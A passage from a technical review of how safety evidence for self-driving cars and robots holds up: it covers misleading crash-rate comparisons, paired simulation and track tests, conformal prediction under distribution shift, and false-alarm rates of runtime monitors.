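Companies usually hold the operating data and choose what to compare it with. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters review of Tesla's correspondence with Swedish and Dutch authorities. Tesla was seeking wider European approval for its Full Self-Driving system, and its executives had called the system up to ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters found several invalid comparisons behind that claim. One slide showed cars with the system travelling more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Traffic-safety researchers objected that this figure assumed Teslas with the system had replaced every vehicle on US roads, and that each was at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced. A human driver also supervises the system, so even a valid crash rate would measure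 the safety of the driver and the system together.

Honest comparisons can also mislead, in either direction. IIHS judged only 22% of the reported crashes on public roads serious enough for a police report, so comparing all of them with police statistics would make the automated cars look more than four times worse. Jang found that towing data can mislead too, because operators send a truck whenever a car can't resume driving by itself, even after slight damage. When Jang counted every towed crash as serious, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers, but no reversing crashes remained when only tows of the other vehicle counted.

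The best protection is data that outsiders can check. Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies the crash reports behind its figures, and Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their own method. But they still had to use Waymo's mileage and the operators' own crash descriptions, which can be incomplete. Jang had a language model judge from the text alone whether each crash deserved a police report. Operators had named a police force elsewhere on the form for 512 crashes. In 237 of these, the text did not mention the police and the model answered no.

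### Who bears the risk

Learning from accidents requires that someone has them. Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the European rules on automated driving have removed the boundary between testing and deployment. In his account, approval never settles the uncertainties about how a vehicle will behave. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicle is on the market, and the public become subjects of "a continuously extended laboratory".

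Waymo responds to calls for delay by arguing that waiting also leads to deaths. It cites RAND modelling in which releasing a system slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for a much better one. That argument works only if the system is safer than human drivers, and nobody knows that for certain when a pilot begins.

A stopping rule can at least limit the harm. Under the rule above, a fleet three times as dangerous as human drivers would usually be off the road by its third injury crash, after about a quarter of a million miles. Human drivers would have had about one injury crash over that distance, so the fleet would have caused about two extra. Unlike the passengers, pedestrians and other drivers did not choose to be involved. Kalra and Paddock suggest that developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability for such pilot programs. This would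 help pay for the injuries but would not give bystanders a say in whether a program goes ahead.

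## Do verdicts reached in simulation hold on physical vehicles?

A fleet's crash record shows how safe its vehicles are, but not whether an engineer's verdict from simulation was right in a particular case. Checking that verdict takes paired tests, which few researchers have run. Two of the most informative attempts are early results from 2019 and 2020, and their controllers and simulators are now outdated. A third, from 2025, replaced the simulated parts of a test with physical ones step by step.

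### Twelve controllers in a corridor

Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve neural networks to steer their lidar-guided model car, six with each of two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. They proved seven of the twelve safe in their model of the corridor. They got no verdict for the other five, because four proofs ran out of time and the software crashed during the fifth.

Each network then drove the car through a real corridor of the same dimensions, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a looser test than the proofs, which required the car to stay 0.3 metres away. Of 120 runs in each condition, 109 were safe with the surfaces covered and 76 with them exposed.

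The proofs made little difference to these results. In the covered corridor, the proved controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs and the others in 45 of 50, or about 90% in both groups. In the exposed corridor, the proved controllers were safe in 47 of 70 runs (67%) and the others in 29 of 50 (58%), but this difference disappears when the controllers are grouped by training algorithm.

| Training algorithm | Proved safe in the model | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
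|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Yes | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | No | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | Yes | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | No | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The TD3 networks handled exposed surfaces whether or not they had been proved safe, and most of the controllers proved safe happened to be TD3 networks. The two DDPG networks that had been proved safe hit the wall in 18 of 20 runs, more often than the DDPG networks without a proof.

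The crashes happened because some laser rays were lost to reflections, which left a gap in the scan where the wall should be. Some networks then steered towards the gap.

The proofs were still valid. Each one applies to every scan the car could receive if every ray measured the distance to the wall it points at. It doesn't establish how the network will respond to a scan with several missing rays. Covering the surfaces did not remove all such faults. The controllers that had been proved safe crashed in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered, although the model allowed no crashes.

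The difficulty of proving a controller safe was a better warning of trouble on the physical car than whether the proof succeeded. The TD3 networks passed when the researchers divided the starting range into strips 0.5 centimetres wide, but the two DDPG networks needed strips of 0.2 centimetres. A proof needs narrower strips when small changes in the readings cause large changes in the car's path, and a network this sensitive is also likely to react badly to a missing ray. With only seven proved controllers, this pattern is plausible but not established.

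### Putting the missing rays into the model

Once Ivanov and colleagues knew the cause of the crashes, they reproduced them in the simulator by removing five random rays near the corner. The four controllers they reran were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car, with the surfaces exposed, the same controllers had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. The fragile controllers now did worse than the robust ones in simulation too, though ten real runs per controller are too few to check the percentages. The team could not train a network that withstood the fault.

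In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) replaced the random fault with one learned from the recorded drives. They estimated the car's position for each real scan, calculated what a perfect lidar would have measured there, and marked the rays where the two differed greatly. They then trained a neural network to predict from the car's position which rays would go missing. The version used in their proof predicted every ray correctly in 87% of scans.

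With this fault model added, the simulator gave fairly realistic results for four of the original controllers.

| Controller | Proved safe in 2019 | Safe runs on the real car | Safe runs in simulation with learned faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, small network | No | 80% | 88% |
| TD3, small network | Yes | 90% | 92% |
| TD3, large network | Yes | 90% | 98% |
| DDPG, large network | No | 0% | 29% |

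Waite and colleagues trained on all 115 of their recorded runs, so the comparison does not test on fresh data. All four simulated figures are higher than the real ones. The first three differences could easily be chance, but the fourth controller crashed in all ten real runs, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its true survival rate were the simulated 29%.

They then trained another network to restore the missing rays, placed it in front of the small TD3 controller, and proved the combination safe in the model with faults. The proof required splitting the problem into 8,236 pieces, which took an average of about three hours of computing each. The new proof covers the fault that had caused the crashes, which the old one did not. But it applies to a controller that was already safe in nine of ten real runs, and to the reflections in one corridor. Nobody has reported driving the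 car with the new component, and Waite and colleagues leave a physical experiment to future work.

### Simulated pedestrians on a test track

Unlike a proof, which covers a whole range of starting positions, a simulated test gives a verdict on a single case that a track crew can try to repeat. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat simulated tests with a full-size Lincoln MKZ. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which uses neural networks to detect obstacles in lidar data. The team used laser scans and photographs to build a digital copy of some streets at a test facility in Concord, California.

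In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. Cases differ only in when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. A run is unsafe if the pedestrian comes within 2.5 metres of the car's centre (40 centimetres from its front bumper). Of the 1,294 cases the team simulated, 2% were unsafe.

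The track tests covered seven cases: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were safe and had only safe cases nearby. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setting up took eight people half a day, and the 23 runs took roughly another half day.

| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
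|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Borderline 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Borderline 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Borderline 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

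Five of the eight runs that the simulator predicted would be unsafe were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the fifteen that it predicted would be safe were safe. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 24 to 91% for the unsafe predictions and 68 to 99.8% for the safe ones. If anything, they are too narrow, because they treat repeated runs of one case as independent. Still, if the simulated verdicts were unrelated to the real outcomes, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

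The distances matched much less well than the verdicts. Half the track runs differed from the simulation by 2.4 metres or more. The car usually stayed farther from the pedestrian on the track than in simulation, but in one run of the third borderline case it came within 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Apollo had alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass first.

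A safety margin large enough to cover the 3.91-metre shortfall would have made the simulator useless. A simulated run would have had to keep 6.41 metres clear to count as safe, and none of the seven cases did.

### How much of the difference was the simulator's fault

Part of the mismatch came from the track equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically, so someone watched a countdown and triggered it by hand. To remove the timing error, Fremont and colleagues took four runs with good position data, worked out when the dummy had moved, and re-simulated each run five times with those timings.

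Fremont and colleagues compared the car's simulated and real paths with the Skorokhod metric, which takes the worst difference in position or timing. On average the paths differed by between 5.05 and 10.88, in metres or seconds. The smallest of these values would raise the required simulated clearance from 2.5 metres to about 7.5, even if the pedestrian's path matched perfectly. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. A second measure, which averages over the whole path, gave differences equivalent to only about a metre, so much of the mismatch comes from the worst moments.

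The five repeats also differed from one another, by between 1.11 and 3.67 on the Skorokhod metric, even though their settings were identical. In one test, the distance between repeats was almost two thirds of the distance to the real run. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs.

Such variation limits how well any two single runs can agree. Suppose a case is unsafe with probability $p$ each time it runs, in a perfect simulator and on the track alike. One simulated run and one track run will then give different verdicts with probability

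$$2p(1-p).$$

For $p = 5/8$, the share of unsafe track runs in the first two cases, that probability is 47%. The three "wrong" verdicts out of eight are therefore no evidence against the simulator. Engineers need to repeat each case several times, both in simulation and on the track, and compare the failure rates.

### Replacing the simulated parts one by one

When a verdict changes between simulation and a physical vehicle, an engineer cannot tell from that alone whether to improve the simulated camera or the simulated car. In 2025 experiments, Lambertenghi and colleagues separated the effects of the two by running the same scenarios on a small car in four set-ups: software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and fully real. Vehicle-in-the-loop made the car's motion real, and mixed reality also used real sensor data, with only selected objects, such as obstacles, drawn in.

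The study tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. The other was a modular system that finds obstacles by simple clustering of depth readings, plans a path around them and follows it. In an easy layout, neither system failed in any set-up. The table shows the failures (collisions or departures from the road) in a harder layout, with obstacles on and just after a bend, and in a room where the network had never driven.

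| Scenario and system | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles near a bend, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles near a bend, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation produced five false alarms for the end-to-end network near the bend and made it look safer than it was in the new room. Simulation also ranked the modular system above the end-to-end network near the bend, but in real runs there, the modular system failed half the time and the end-to-end network completed every run.

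Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one, and its left turns were 45% too tight. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of this error because it used the physical car's actual motion. The end-to-end network still left the road in all five runs, and its failures stopped only when it received real camera images.

That network was trained on nearly 180,000 real images, and the simulated ones looked quite different from real ones. On a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The real background in the new room probably caused the network to make errors. The simulator did not reproduce that change in appearance well enough to show the problem.

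For the modular system, Lambertenghi and colleagues could test the role of perception directly by bypassing obstacle detection and giving the planner the obstacles' true positions. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, and the largest distance between real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The remaining errors in the simulated car's motion were too small to change the outcome.

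The samples are small. The difference between five failures and none is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between four and none for the modular system is less certain, and three runs in the new room are weak evidence by themselves. Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row, and near the bend its collisions happened at the same obstacle as the real ones.

However, mixed reality has its own errors. When two obstacles stood 1.6 metres away, the virtual versions drawn into the camera image overlapped the real ones by only 29%. Mixed reality also requires a physical car and a tracking system, so a team cannot run thousands of cases overnight.

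Perception need not be the weak point for every vehicle. In Jäger and colleagues' experiments, the delivery robot strayed because the monitor's model left out wheel slip and motor delay. Lambertenghi and colleagues used a small car at low speed and a simulator without photorealistic graphics, which may have made perception look worse and motion look better than they would on a full-size car. They expect industrial simulators to have similar problems, but of a different size.

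### Simulators that disagree

A team without a test vehicle can at least run its cases in a second simulator. If the verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong about the real vehicle. An early comparison, *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Two of its three measures of how dangerous a test was gave mostly consistent values across the simulators, but the third did not. The paper suggests avoiding measures that depend on components that vary between simulators, such as sensors.

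Pass/fail verdicts can also differ between simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) describe a lane-keeping network that stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in two others, on a 70-metre road with three bends. They searched for failures of three such networks and checked whether each failure recurred in other simulators. On average, 47% recurred when the search used a single simulator. The share rose to 70% when the search ran every case in two simulators and favoured cases on which the two agreed.

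About half the failures found by an ordinary search may be specific to one simulator. The other half are better candidates for a track test, but agreement between simulators doesn't prove that these failures would occur on a real vehicle, because the simulators may share an error.

Disagreement between simulators is at least partly predictable. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) paired fast simulators with detailed ones. The fast ones simplify the vehicle's motion, and in the emergency-braking tests they also gave the driving software the exact positions of obstacles. After running sample cases in both, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the two verdicts would match, based on settings such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance. The search for failures then used the detailed simulator only where the classifier predicted a mismatch. On average,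 it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used the detailed simulator throughout.

"Confirmed" here means that the failure occurred in the detailed simulator, not on a road. In principle, a team could train the same kind of classifier on pairs of simulated and physical runs and use it to decide which cases to test on the track. Training it would require many more paired runs than the 23 that Fremont and colleagues obtained.

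Simulation results can also vary between runs of the same test. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that vehicles in the CARLA simulator took noticeably different paths in repeated tests with the same starting conditions. A later study by Osikowicz and colleagues, summarised in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), found that a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that the same test might pass once and fail the next time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency (programs running at the same time) as possible sources of flakiness. The exact repeatability that the European rule demands may be hard to achieve with such tools.

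### What 235 studies leave unanswered

Researchers have put far more work into narrowing the reality gap than into checking whether verdicts reached in simulation hold on physical vehicles. In their October 2026 survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues found that 179 (76%) proposed ways to reduce the gap, such as making simulated images more realistic, while the other 56 only measured it.

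The survey sorts the measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies reported measurements from at least two families. Nine of these covered at least three families, and three covered all four.

Even the 61 studies may not have traced an error from the sensor to the safety verdict, since a study can report image quality and collision rates without testing whether one affects the other. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues could not determine from their data how many did, or how often simulated and physical verdicts agree. Only eight studies reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate, and 188 reported no public code, data or other material that outsiders could use to work out the agreement.

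The survey calls for shared collections of paired simulation and physical runs that report all four combinations of passing and failing. The track tests by Fremont and colleagues give one such table: 5 runs were unsafe in both settings, 14 were safe in both, 3 were unsafe only in simulation, and 1 was unsafe only on the track. The overall agreement rate of 83% does not distinguish the three false alarms from the one dangerous miss. A team could also raise that rate by adding easy cases that are safe in both settings, so the survey recommends reporting routine cases separately from those near the pass/fail threshold.

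### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Simulation helped Fremont and colleagues decide where to test. Cases that were unsafe in simulation were about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track as cases that were safe in simulation. The team found six unsafe runs in 23 on the track. If they had chosen cases at random, and 2% of those were unsafe on the track, as in the simulator, 23 runs would have produced about 0.5 unsafe runs on average.

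The same data give almost no information about how often the car would fail on the track overall. One of the fifteen runs that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track, and the 95% interval for the share of such cases that fail is 0.2 to 32%. Since 98% of all simulated cases were safe, this share almost entirely determines the overall failure rate. Combining the observed shares gives a rate of about 8%, four times the simulated one, but anything from under 1% to about a third would fit the data. The 8% is probably too high, because ten of the fifteen runs came from cases the team had picked because they were close to unsafe ones.

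The search worked partly because most of the failures started in software that ran both in simulation and on the track. Of the six unsafe track runs, Fremont and colleagues attributed four to Apollo's planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and one, the collision, to a failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A planner that switches between yielding and going ahead can do so in a simulator too. But searching the original corridor model could not have led Ivanov and colleagues to the reflective surfaces, because the proved controllers had no failures in that model.

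A team can therefore use simulation to choose promising cases for the track, but to estimate a failure rate it also needs physical runs of cases drawn at random. Bounding that rate at 1% takes 300 or so runs without a failure. At 23 runs a day, a crew of eight would need about 13 days to test one manoeuvre at one junction.

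## Do guarantees and monitors survive a change in the data?

Light, load, tyres and software can change after the 13 days of track tests. Whether a guarantee or a monitor still works depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of change

The inputs can change while the physics stays the same. For example, spacecraft navigation software learns to recognise satellites from rendered images, which lack the glints and hard shadows that direct sunlight produces on foil. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, points out that the rendered and real images in a standard test set show the satellite at similar distances and differ only in appearance.

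The dynamics can also change while the readings stay accurate. A humanoid robot carrying an unexpected load still measures its joint angles correctly, but the same motor command now has a different effect. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) included such loads in its trials on a physical robot.

Slow drift is hard to notice because each run closely resembles the one before. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm whose gripper pads wear down. Dejavu assumes an unchanging environment, so it does not cover this case.

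A sensor fault makes the readings themselves wrong, as happened when laser rays went missing in Ivanov and colleagues' corridor. Real events often combine several kinds of change. Rain, for example, alters the taxi's camera images, lengthens its braking distance and scatters its laser rays.

### How conformal prediction works and where it breaks

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to build an interval that contains the true value at a stated rate. Suppose the taxi's network estimates the distance to pedestrians, and the team has kept 99 photographs with measured distances out of training. The team sorts the network's errors on these photographs by size and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.8 metres, as the margin. If the network estimates 20 metres for a new photograph, the interval runs from 19.2 to 20.8 metres. Intervals built this way contain the true distance 95% of the time.

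This works for any network because the argument uses only ranks. Add the new photograph's error to the other 99. If the 100 photographs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval misses only if that rank is above 95, which has a probability of 5%. In general, for $n$ calibration cases and an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, the margin is the error with rank

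$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 99 photographs, about one team in twenty would get a margin that covers less than 91% of new cases.

If the team took its photographs at noon and the taxi drives at dusk, the errors at dusk will probably be larger. The new error is then more likely to have a high rank, and the argument fails. How far the hit rate can fall depends on the total variation distance $d$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two sets of conditions:

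$$d=\sup_A\,\big|P_{\text{live}}(A)-P_{\text{cal}}(A)\big|.$$

"The error is within the margin" is one such event. It has a probability of at least 95% under the calibration conditions, so

$$P_{\text{live}}(\text{error}\le\text{margin})\ \ge\ 0.95-d.$$

A shift of 0.10 can therefore reduce a 95% guarantee to 85%. Suppose low sun affects a tenth of the taxi's photographs and pushes their errors beyond the margin, when all of them would otherwise have been within it. The shift is 0.10, and the hit rate falls to 85%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general version, in which each calibration case may differ from the live data by a different amount.

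### A guarantee from rendered images

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured this loss on photographs. Their network finds eleven known points on a satellite, and they use conformal prediction to draw a disk around each one, larger where the network is less confident. Any position and orientation of the satellite that puts all eleven points inside their disks is a possible answer, and the true one should be among these at the stated rate. If no answer fits all the disks, the software flags the image as unreliable.

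The researchers calibrated the disks on rendered images and tested them on 9,531 photographs of a physical model of the satellite, some in soft light and some under a harsh lamp.

| Stated hit rate | Soft light, rendered calibration images | Harsh light, rendered calibration images | Soft light, translated calibration images | Harsh light, translated calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
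| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 92.1% | 87.9% |

Testing only the 95% setting would have suggested that the guarantee survived. The disks were large at that setting, presumably because the network had made large errors on a few per cent of the rendered images. At the 90% setting the disks were smaller, and many photographs fell outside them. For 8.0% of the soft-light photographs and 18.1% of the harsh-light ones, the software returned a set of answers that looked normal but left out the true one. It flagged the remaining misses.

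The 70% row shows how pessimistic the total variation bound can be. The hit rate under harsh light was 1.5% instead of 70%, so the shift had a size of at least 0.68. For the 95% setting, the bound then guarantees a hit rate of no more than 27%, although the actual rate was 96.8%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a bound based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is often much smaller because it compares the two error distributions only at each possible margin. This bound would hardly help here, since the drop from 70% to 1.5% occurs at a single margin and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is therefore also at least 0.68.

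For the "translated" columns, Chenni and colleagues trained a second network to make rendered images look like the photographs without changing the satellite's position, then calibrated on the results. They already knew the satellite's position in each rendered image, so they didn't have to label any photographs. At the 90% setting, undetected misses fell to 2.9% under both kinds of light.

To achieve this, the disks' typical radius had to grow from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111 in the examples shown. In soft light, the median error in the satellite's estimated position rose from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres. The method also needs unlabelled photographs from the operating conditions. It has no formal guarantee, because measuring the remaining shift would require labelled photographs.

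A less accurate network can do far worse. Dolgov tested a deliberately simple network on the same photographs. Its regions for the satellite's orientation were meant to contain the true orientation 90% of the time, but did so in only 9 to 15% of harsh-light photographs.

### What the other repairs cost

Reweighting counts each calibration case according to how much more often it occurs in service than in the calibration data. A case $x$ gets the weight

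$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{live}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}.$$

If rain makes up 10% of the calibration photographs and 30% of those in service, reweighting counts each rainy photograph three times and each dry one about 0.78 times. A hundred photographs weighted this way carry about as much information as 69 unweighted ones. The team has to know how often each condition occurs in service relative to calibration, and the calibration data must include every condition that occurs in service. Dolgov therefore rules out reweighting for the spacecraft problem. Reweighting also cannot correct for a scratched lens, which changes the errors rather than how often each scene occurs.

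Robust versions need a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the shift. The team then adds $\epsilon$ to the hit rate it wants and calibrates the margin for the total, so a 95% guarantee with an $\epsilon$ of 0.03 means calibrating for 98%. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05 or more, the margin for a 95% guarantee becomes infinite.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on simulated drone swarms in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their monitor forecasts a drone's path and computes a lower bound on how well the flight will meet its requirements, such as staying clear of obstacles and reaching a goal. They calibrated it on flights with a reference speed of 6 and tested it at 5.9. This change of less than 2% produced an estimated shift of 0.172, so the monitor could not give a guarantee above 82.8%. To guarantee 80%, it needed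 a margin that covered about 97% of the calibration flights.

With that margin, the monitor met its target on average over 50 repetitions. In a harder task that also required the drones to stay in contact with an observer, the uncorrected version fell short of its target. But Zhao and colleagues used test flights to estimate the shift, and a team would not have those before deployment. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating the total variation distance impractical without the probability densities of both datasets.

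Adaptive versions need no advance knowledge of the shift because they adjust after each outcome. Jadhav and colleagues apply one to a monitor that gives a robot arm's runs a risk score between 0 and 1. After each successful run, the alarm threshold $\tau$ changes according to

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau+\eta\,\big(\mathbf 1[M>\tau]-\alpha\big),$$

where $M$ is the highest score in the run, $\alpha = 0.1$ is the target false-alarm rate and $\eta = 0.05$ sets the step size. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run without one lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one successful run in ten sets off an alarm.

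After $N$ successful runs, the average false-alarm rate is within $21/N$ of the target, however conditions change. This margin is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 runs but 21 points after 100, which is too wide to be useful. Even when the average is close to the target, false alarms can cluster. Starting from its lowest setting, the threshold could allow 23 in a row before it rose above every possible score. If the taxi used the same rule for its distance intervals, it could have a similar streak of misses just after the weather changed.

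Applying the rule also requires knowing how each run ended. Operators can usually see whether a robot arm has completed its task, but Dolgov notes that a spacecraft in orbit gets no such feedback on its estimates.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting failures

A monitor can instead watch for signs that conditions have changed. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, which learns to compress and rebuild camera images from normal driving. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between an image and its rebuilt copy suggests the car is in a situation it may not handle. SelfOracle fits a probability curve to the differences from normal driving and sets the alarm threshold in the curve's upper tail.

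*Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) applied the idea to a drone's heading commands. The drone's only obstacle camera faces forward, so the drone often turns back and forth when it cannot find a way past an obstacle. The monitor checks for this turning. When it correctly predicted an unsafe flight, its first warning came on average 42 to 50 seconds before the drone got within a metre of an obstacle.

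Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger, however. In the two sets of flights that MazraehKhatiri examined, 26% and 50% of the hesitant flights ended safely, while 11% and 36% of the unsafe flights showed no hesitation. Even a perfect detector of hesitation would therefore raise false alarms and miss some unsafe flights.

These drone flights were all simulated, but Munn and colleagues tested their monitor on a physical humanoid robot. The monitor learned from simulation what normal joint readings look like, but they set its alarm thresholds using three one-minute runs of the real robot. They then staged 63 runs with faults such as pushes, added loads, motor failures and delays, and recorded 15 normal runs.

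*Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) transferred its detector only from one simulator to another. It set the threshold so that 1% of normal readings in the first simulator would trigger an alarm.

| Monitor | Threshold set on | Tested on | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MazraehKhatiri, first set | Simulated flights | Simulated flights | 12 of 25 unsafe flights | 17 of 164 safe flights |
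| MazraehKhatiri, second set | Simulated flights | Simulated flights | 18 of 138 unsafe flights | 42 of 404 safe flights |
| *Neural Fidelity Calibration*, rough ground | One simulator | Another simulator | About 1 in 5 abnormal readings | Up to 7% of normal readings |
| Munn and colleagues | Three real runs | Physical robot | 7 of 63 faulty runs | 1 of 15 normal runs |

The humanoid result is encouraging, particularly because a rival detector missed 45 of the 63 faults and raised false alarms in 9 of the 15 normal runs. But with one false alarm in only 15 runs, the true false-alarm rate could be from 0.2% to 32%.

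Other monitors have missed their targets. In *RESCUE* (2026), a robot monitor with a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 26.5%. In more than half of the episodes where the timing could be compared, every monitor in that study also raised its alarm too late for the robot to recover.

Some high detection scores may also be misleading, because failed runs often last longer and a monitor can appear to predict failure when it mostly measures elapsed time. One monitor in *RESCUE* ranked a failed run above a successful one 98% of the time, but only 64% of the time after a correction for run length.

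Much of the evidence on driving monitors still comes from simulation. *EvoEye* (2026), which presents a monitor trained in simulation, calls for validation on real driving data. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares monitors on recordings from a single simulator and leaves open whether acting on their alarms would make driving safer. Real data is common in the wider field of detecting anomalies in vehicles, where *Systematic Review* (2024) counted 136 studies that trained on real data, 50 on simulated data and 15 on both. However, it classed a study as using real data even if the researchers added simulated attacks to the recordings.

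### From one per cent to 360 alarms an hour

The number of false alarms a 1% false-alarm rate produces depends on whether the rate applies to each run or to each reading. At ten readings a second, a monitor makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a 1% rate per reading would produce 360 false alarms an hour. To raise only one false alarm in an eight-hour shift, the monitor could be wrong on just one normal reading in 288,000.

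Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also real ones. *DeepGuard* (2021), which presents a failure predictor for simulated cars, chose a threshold for 5% false alarms because one for 1% left almost no detections. If the 5% rate applied to every reading, a monitor taking ten readings a second would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour.

Another remedy is to raise an alarm only after three suspicious readings in a row. If readings were independent, the chance of three false ones in a row would be one in a million, which would mean about one false alarm every 28 hours. But readings a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. If each false reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 360 false readings an hour arrive in about 36 bursts, and about 29 of these last for at least three readings. The driver still gets an alarm roughly every two minutes. SelfOracle smooths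 its scores over successive frames, which helps with single odd images but not with a minute of low sun.

Dependence between readings also makes a dataset smaller than it looks. For an average, such as the mean distance error, $n$ readings with a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbours carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones, if the correlation fades steadily with time. With a correlation of 0.99, an hour of 36,000 readings is worth about 180. The formula is still too generous if the whole hour has the same weather and calibration error.

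Munn and colleagues' three calibration minutes contain 9,000 readings at 50 a second. If those readings were independent, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.04% of later readings would exceed the highest one. If the minutes are instead treated as three independent runs, the team can be 95% confident only that at most 63% of later runs will exceed it. The researchers sensibly set their thresholds well above the maximum, but they chose the size of that margin by judgement.

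MazraehKhatiri's flight data have the same problem in two ways. The monitor reads five-second windows, each of which shares half its data with the next. The first set of 189 flights also came from only 21 arrangements of obstacles, each flown nine times, so it provides less evidence about new arrangements than 189 flights with different arrangements would.

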